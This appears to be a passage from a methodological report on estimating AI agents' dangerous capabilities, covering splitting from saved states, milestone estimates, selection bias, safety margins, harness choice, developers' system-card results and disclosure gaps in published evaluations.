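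A more serious problem arises when success in different stages has a common cause. If an agent chooses the right approach in 30% of runs and then passes all four stages, but otherwise fails them all, its true success rate is 30%. Separate tests of the stages, each from a fresh start, would find a 30% success rate in each, and multiplying these rates would give an overall estimate of 0.81%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two stages, where the effect is smaller.

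### Restarting from saved states

Splitting avoids hand-made starting points by using states from the agent's own runs. Researchers have studied the method since the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). For an agent, it could work as follows:

1. Run the agent 100 times from the beginning, and save a copy of everything each time it passes the first stage.
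2. Start 100 runs of the second stage from these copies, using each copy about equally often.
3. Save a copy from every run that passes the second stage, and continue in the same way to the end.
4. Multiply the success rates of the stages.

Because the starting states come from real runs, they include the passwords the agent found and the approach it chose. The estimate is unbiased if the copies are complete. For a cyber task, a complete copy includes the conversation, the files and running programs on every machine, and the number of tokens left. It may be impossible to restore the agent exactly if the provider hides part of the model's reasoning. Splitting also needs some randomness in the model's output so that runs from the same copy can take different paths.

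*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes a version of the method used in simulations of self-driving cars. It discards the simulations furthest from a violation and replaces them with copies of the others. Each copy starts from the moment the original crossed a danger threshold and simulates the rest of the drive again.

Splitting becomes unreliable when very few runs pass an early stage. In the password example, 100 runs of the first stage would produce about 30 saved states. The standard error of the second stage's success rate would be about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 if every run had its own starting state. With only three saved states, the standard error would be about 12 points, because all three might happen to include the password. An evaluator should therefore report how many different first-stage runs the later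 results come from.

The number of stages is a compromise. With too few, completing each stage is still a rare event. According to *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016), too much splitting makes computation grow exponentially. This happens if every success starts several new runs, but fixing the total number of runs in each stage, for example at 100, prevents it.

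Some early evidence comes from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which applied splitting to a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to estimate how often rare behaviours occur. Splitting gave fewer estimates of zero than competing methods and was often more accurate. However, the experiment did not involve restarting long agent runs, where the main difficulty is copying the environment.

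### Milestones in ordinary runs

AISI's cyber range records how many of 32 steps an agent completes. These scores come from full runs, so they avoid artificial starting points, but they don't make the probability of a rare completion easier to estimate. If 8 of 10 runs reach step 10, 4 reach step 20, 1 reaches step 28 and none finishes, the success rates between these points are 8/10, 4/8, 1/4 and 0/1. When these rates are multiplied, the intermediate counts cancel, so the product equals the observed completion rate, which is zero.

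To learn more about completion, the evaluator has to start additional runs from later states, using milestones to choose them. In the example, the evaluator could restart from the four states saved at step 20, which is safer than relying on the single run that reached step 28. Restarting could save many tokens on this range, because completing the attack from the beginning takes so many.

### Google DeepMind's estimates

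Google DeepMind used both hand-made starting points and expert help in its 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations. Phuong and colleagues tested whether Gemini models could do tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up their own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe how the milestone method worked on one task, "Implement paper". The evaluators divided it into four milestones, prepared a starting state for each, and ran the agent ten times from every state. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 runs.

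From this result, Phuong and colleagues calculated a less than 1 in 2,700 chance of completing the whole task in one attempt, with 97.5% probability under their statistical model. If the same 40 failures had been full runs, a similar calculation would have given an upper bound of about 9%. The much lower figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the success rates of the four milestones can be multiplied.

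In expert best-of-*N*, the agent proposes several next actions and a human expert picks the best. The evaluator then lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. One way is to treat each choice among eight proposals as a one-in-eight chance that the agent would have made it alone. After three such choices, a successful run would count as a 1 in 512 chance of the agent succeeding alone. But if six of the eight proposals would have worked each time, the agent would have made three good choices by itself 42% of the time.

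Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined the accuracy of both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Both gave less noisy estimates than ordinary repeated runs, but the estimates were biased. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks. Expert best-of-*N* underestimated it by more, and on every task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in how the method adjusts for the expert's help.

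Underestimation is the more dangerous error here, because it can make a capable model look safe. The milestone method is prone to it partly because an agent may skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and the product of the milestone rates leaves out these successes. Before relying on the estimate, an evaluator can apply the same method to an easier task of the same kind, where full runs succeed often enough to check the result.

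### What a failed attempt costs

Even an accurate success rate for one attempt doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. Pass@*k* measures this when every attempt starts from the beginning. In a staged attack, the risk also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure.

For example, an attacker might have a 1% chance of passing each of four stages and make 100 attempts, each at a single stage. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing all four stages is about one in a million. If the attacker keeps each completed stage, the chance rises to 1.8%, because any four successes in the 100 attempts are enough.

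Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to the 40 failed runs on "Implement paper". They calculated, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent's overall chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only up to 10 if the agent keeps every milestone. Both figures assume that the prepared states are at least as easy as the ones the agent would reach by itself, which cannot be tested with the 40 runs.

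In a cyberattack, it is often more realistic to assume that the attacker keeps their progress after a failed step, since a stolen password usually still works. But if defenders notice the failure and reset the machines, the attacker may lose all of that progress.

When an agent keeps its progress only at certain checkpoints, some milestones need more testing than others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for very rare successes, the most efficient test puts almost all its runs into the stretches between checkpoints that the agent is unlikely to complete within its allowed attempts. It divides those runs equally among the milestones in these stretches. If all the milestones are about equally hard, these are the longest stretches, because the agent has to pass every milestone in a stretch without failing.

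## How should sensitivity results enter a safety decision?

To decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, a developer has to reduce a grid of scores to one number it can compare with a threshold. The average score and the best score are both natural choices, and they can lead to opposite decisions. In this invented example, two models attempt a set of attack tasks in four configurations. The developer adds safeguards to any model that can complete half of the tasks.

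| Configuration | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, small budget | 40% | 5% |
| Structured scaffold, small budget | 42% | 10% |
| Simple scaffold, large budget | 44% | 25% |
| Structured scaffold, large budget | 46% | 80% |
| Average | 43% | 30% |
| Best | 46% | 80% |

Anyone who combines the structured scaffold with the large budget gets 80% from Model B. But Model B has a lower average than Model A, and neither average reaches 50%, so a developer who used averages would add no safeguards.

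The average score across set-ups estimates the result of a set-up chosen without much care, but a capability threshold concerns the best result that a relevant actor could obtain at a plausible cost. The International Network similarly recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and for a dangerous capability the worst case is the highest score.

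The relevant score depends on who the actor is. If the structured scaffold is free to download, the 80% score applies to almost everyone. If it takes a specialist team six months to build, a lone criminal is limited to 25%. A 25% success rate may still be enough, because ten independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

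Sensitivity results can also help a developer choose safeguards. For Model B, the budget accounts for 57% of the variance between configurations, the scaffold for 25% and their interaction for 18%. These shares describe the whole grid, but an attacker would use the best configuration, so it is more useful to look at how far the success rate falls when one part of that configuration changes. Returning to the small budget cuts the rate from 80% to 10%, and returning to the simple scaffold instead cuts it to 25%. A limit on tokens per user might therefore help, unless attackers can spread the work over several accounts. The developer has less control over the scaffold, which can run on the attacker's own computer.

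### Selection bias

Suppose ten configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and an evaluator runs each one 50 times. Each score has a standard error of 6.5 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 40%. If the threshold for safeguards were 40%, the highest score would reach it by chance more than half the time.

The bias grows with the number of configurations. The best score would average about 35% with three configurations and 46% with 100. A developer who tried three configurations on an old model and 100 on a new one would see an improvement of about 11 points, even if the two models were equally capable.

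Readers can allow for this only if they know how many configurations the evaluator tried. The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. It also says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning a set-up on the data used for the final results.

As with prompts, the remedy is to measure the chosen configuration again on fresh runs and tasks. In the example, 200 fresh runs of that configuration would score 30% on average, with a standard error of about 3 points.

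Fresh runs give an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, but a better one may have scored lower by chance. If one of the ten configurations has a true success rate of 40% and the others stay at 30%, the better one scores highest only about half the time. The highest score averages about 43%, which is above even the best configuration's true rate. Fresh runs of the top-scoring configuration average about 35%, which is below the 40% an attacker could get from the best one.

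An evaluator can reduce this second error by keeping the top three configurations, which would include the best one about four times in five. A second round with more runs can then separate them. The final score should still come from new runs, because picking the second-round winner introduces the same bias to a smaller degree.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

Even an unbiased score for the best tested configuration is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better configuration. According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

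OpenAI distinguishes this unavoidable uncertainty from poor testing. It considers a capability score a measurement failure if the harness or budget stopped the system from showing something it could otherwise do. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to set by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

A developer can allow for better elicitation later by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. How early it should act depends on how much elicitation is likely to improve while the model is in use. In the forecasting study that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 33% to 62%, a gain of about 1.2 in log-odds. A developer that expected a similar gain and had a threshold of 50% would need to act at a measured score of 23%.

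Sampling error requires a further margin. With 200 runs, the measured score would have to be about 17% or lower for the whole 95% interval to stay below 23%. The calculation also assumes that a gain on one model and one set of software tasks roughly predicts gains elsewhere, which it may not.

Sensitivity results can replace part of this guesswork. If each doubling of the token budget adds 3 points, and the price per token is likely to fall to a quarter while the model is in use, attackers will be able to afford two more doublings, which would add about 6 points. If the score stays flat as the budget grows, a smaller allowance for cheaper tokens is justified, but the allowance for new scaffolds should not shrink, because a better scaffold might make use of tokens that the current one wastes.

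### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the tests behind the release of one of the most capable current models. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant. It describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could elicit more.

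OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether Astra could give meaningful help to a novice, which is OpenAI's "High" level of capability. The tests' thresholds come from the performance of human experts. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts refusals as successes.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
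| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The scoring rule changes the result of the tacit-knowledge test. The two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, and of the two, only the score that counts those 16 as successes puts Astra above the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, uses a third rule, which leaves out refused questions. On this test, that rule would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

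OpenAI calls the refusal-adjusted score a conservative upper bound but describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound. Both can be right because they concern different sources of error. Counting refusals as successes gives the model the highest possible score on the questions it refused, but a better prompt or scaffold might still raise its score on the questions it answered.

With this adjustment, three of the four scores exceed their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treats the model as High, though it says further laboratory studies may change this conclusion. A precautionary rating works as an unquantified safety margin, because the developer applies the safeguards before it is certain that the model needs them.

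The margin is less clear at the "Critical" level, which concerns help for experts in creating new threats. OpenAI compared Astra's four scores directly with the thresholds, and all four fell short. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a type of virus shell used to deliver genes will package. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so a 14% improvement would cross it. The previous model scored 0.529, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that progress on this test has been slow. OpenAI describes the threshold as preliminary.

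Some of OpenAI's cyber scores already measure a best case. ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, combines the progress from five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any attempt lets the attacker run arbitrary code. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. No setting could have raised a perfect score, so this result can't show whether reasoning effort affects hacking ability. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's training data included information about some of the flaws.

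In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's distance from the threshold for automated AI research in words. It concludes that the model does not cross the threshold and is "not close" to substituting for Anthropic's own researchers and engineers. It also compares the model's research abilities with those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. A reader can't convert "not close" into a margin to compare with the likely gain from a better scaffold.

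A small error in describing the set-up can also change how readers interpret a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a budget of 1 million tokens for one evaluation. Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget six days after publication. A reader of the original description could reasonably have expected a larger budget to raise the score.

### One standard set-up or one for each model

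Decisions about a new model often depend on comparisons with older ones, as with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Evaluators disagree about whether these comparisons should use one standard set-up for every model. The evidence below comes from general agent benchmarks unless stated otherwise.

*AgentCompass* (2026) found that models' scores on office and coding tasks changed substantially with the harness, and that some of the differences might come from harness versions or from adjustments for a particular benchmark. It argues for a standard, open framework with the same settings, code and reporting rules for everyone. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example of when a fixed set-up is appropriate. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models, so readers could tell a change in the models from a change in the measurement.

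The main objection to a standard harness is that it isn't neutral. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that every harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others, and that holding one fixed would rule out gains from improving it. In its experiment, switching harnesses reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. Similarly, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, a dangerous-capability test, when the harness used compaction.

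Tailoring the set-up can raise scores substantially. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the model's release, quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests models in unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63%, and 99% with a new adapter harness for its provider. The higher score shows what the model and adapter can do together, so comparing it with another model's score in the ordinary harness would exaggerate the difference between the models.

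*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) proposes one track for comparing models in a fixed or matched set-up and another for comparing complete agents whose builders can optimise everything around the model. Separating them would reward scaffold improvements without crediting them to the model.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) includes both shared and native set-ups. Its main comparison covers three models in four shared harnesses on six benchmarks, with four repetitions and 35,472 planned runs. The paper also tests GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither of these models is in the shared comparison, so their scores can't be used to measure how much a model gains from its native harness. That would require running each model in both its native harness and a shared one.

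Evaluators could also give every model the same amount of elicitation work instead of the same harness. For example, each model could get two weeks of an engineer's time and $20,000 of test runs, and the evaluator would then measure the resulting set-ups on fresh tasks. The scores would be easier to compare than those from uneven tuning, although engineers may do better with a type of model they already know.

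The tailored score should usually take priority in deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because an attacker has no reason to use the evaluator's standard harness. The standard score is more useful for tracking progress. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the standard harness has become a poor fit for the model.

### Reporting guidance

Several organisations have published advice on what an evaluation report should contain. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduced a draft guide called AI 800-2. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and intends the practices to be voluntary. The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft.

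| Organisation | Subject | Advice on the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Design for comparability, realistic conditions and cost control, as the International Network summarises it |
| International Network | The same, mainly for outside evaluators | Record the provider, safeguards, model version and every setting tried, and keep full logs |
| AISI | Agents | Report performance as a curve over the token budget |
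| OpenAI | Outside evaluations of advanced systems | State the claim, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, including retries, time and cost |

The guides differ most in how they treat variation between set-ups. An evaluator could follow OpenAI's list after testing a single configuration. Readers would then know what the evaluator tested, but not how much the score would change with a different configuration. AISI's curves show how the score changes with the token budget. An evaluator could do the same for other factors by publishing the score of every configuration, along with the result of fresh runs for the best one.

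The guides also leave much of the final judgement to others. The International Network leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. OpenAI asks reports to explain how closely the test matches the broader claim, but doesn't suggest how large the safety margin should be.

Fully disclosing a dangerous-capability test could help attackers by giving them a detailed description of the best attack set-up. OpenAI makes its recommendations subject to security and confidentiality. An evaluator could publish the scores and budgets but give the prompts and scaffold only to the developer and the relevant government institutes.

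### What published research discloses

Most published research falls far short of these recommendations. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. These papers are not dangerous-capability evaluations, but policymakers may rely on them to judge what AI can do.

The audit used a language model to extract information from each paper, then compared the strongest model in the paper with the strongest one available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap among the 12,668 papers with enough information was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier version of the audit, which Starace cites, covered 4,766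 papers and found a gap of 10.85 points.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Few papers give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that slow publication could account for much of the larger gap found under the 180-day assumption. The direction of the gap is more certain, because the median stayed positive under every assumption they tried.

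The gap also measures only which model the researchers chose, and not how well they elicited its capabilities. The evidence on set-ups comes from the 4,766 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read:

- Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% stated whether it was on.
- Among papers on models that could use tools, 6% stated whether the model had any.
- Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The rate rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

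Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much such settings might matter together by starting from a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and applying nine downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and a weaker scaffold. Compounding the separate losses leaves a score of 9.9%. The result is rough because six of the nine losses are estimates and the other three also involve a change of model. They acknowledge that the factors interact in practice, so the true combined loss could be larger or smaller.

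Missing details matter more when a paper makes a broad claim. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. They did not rerun any experiments, so the audit can't show how many of these conclusions a newer model or a better set-up would overturn.
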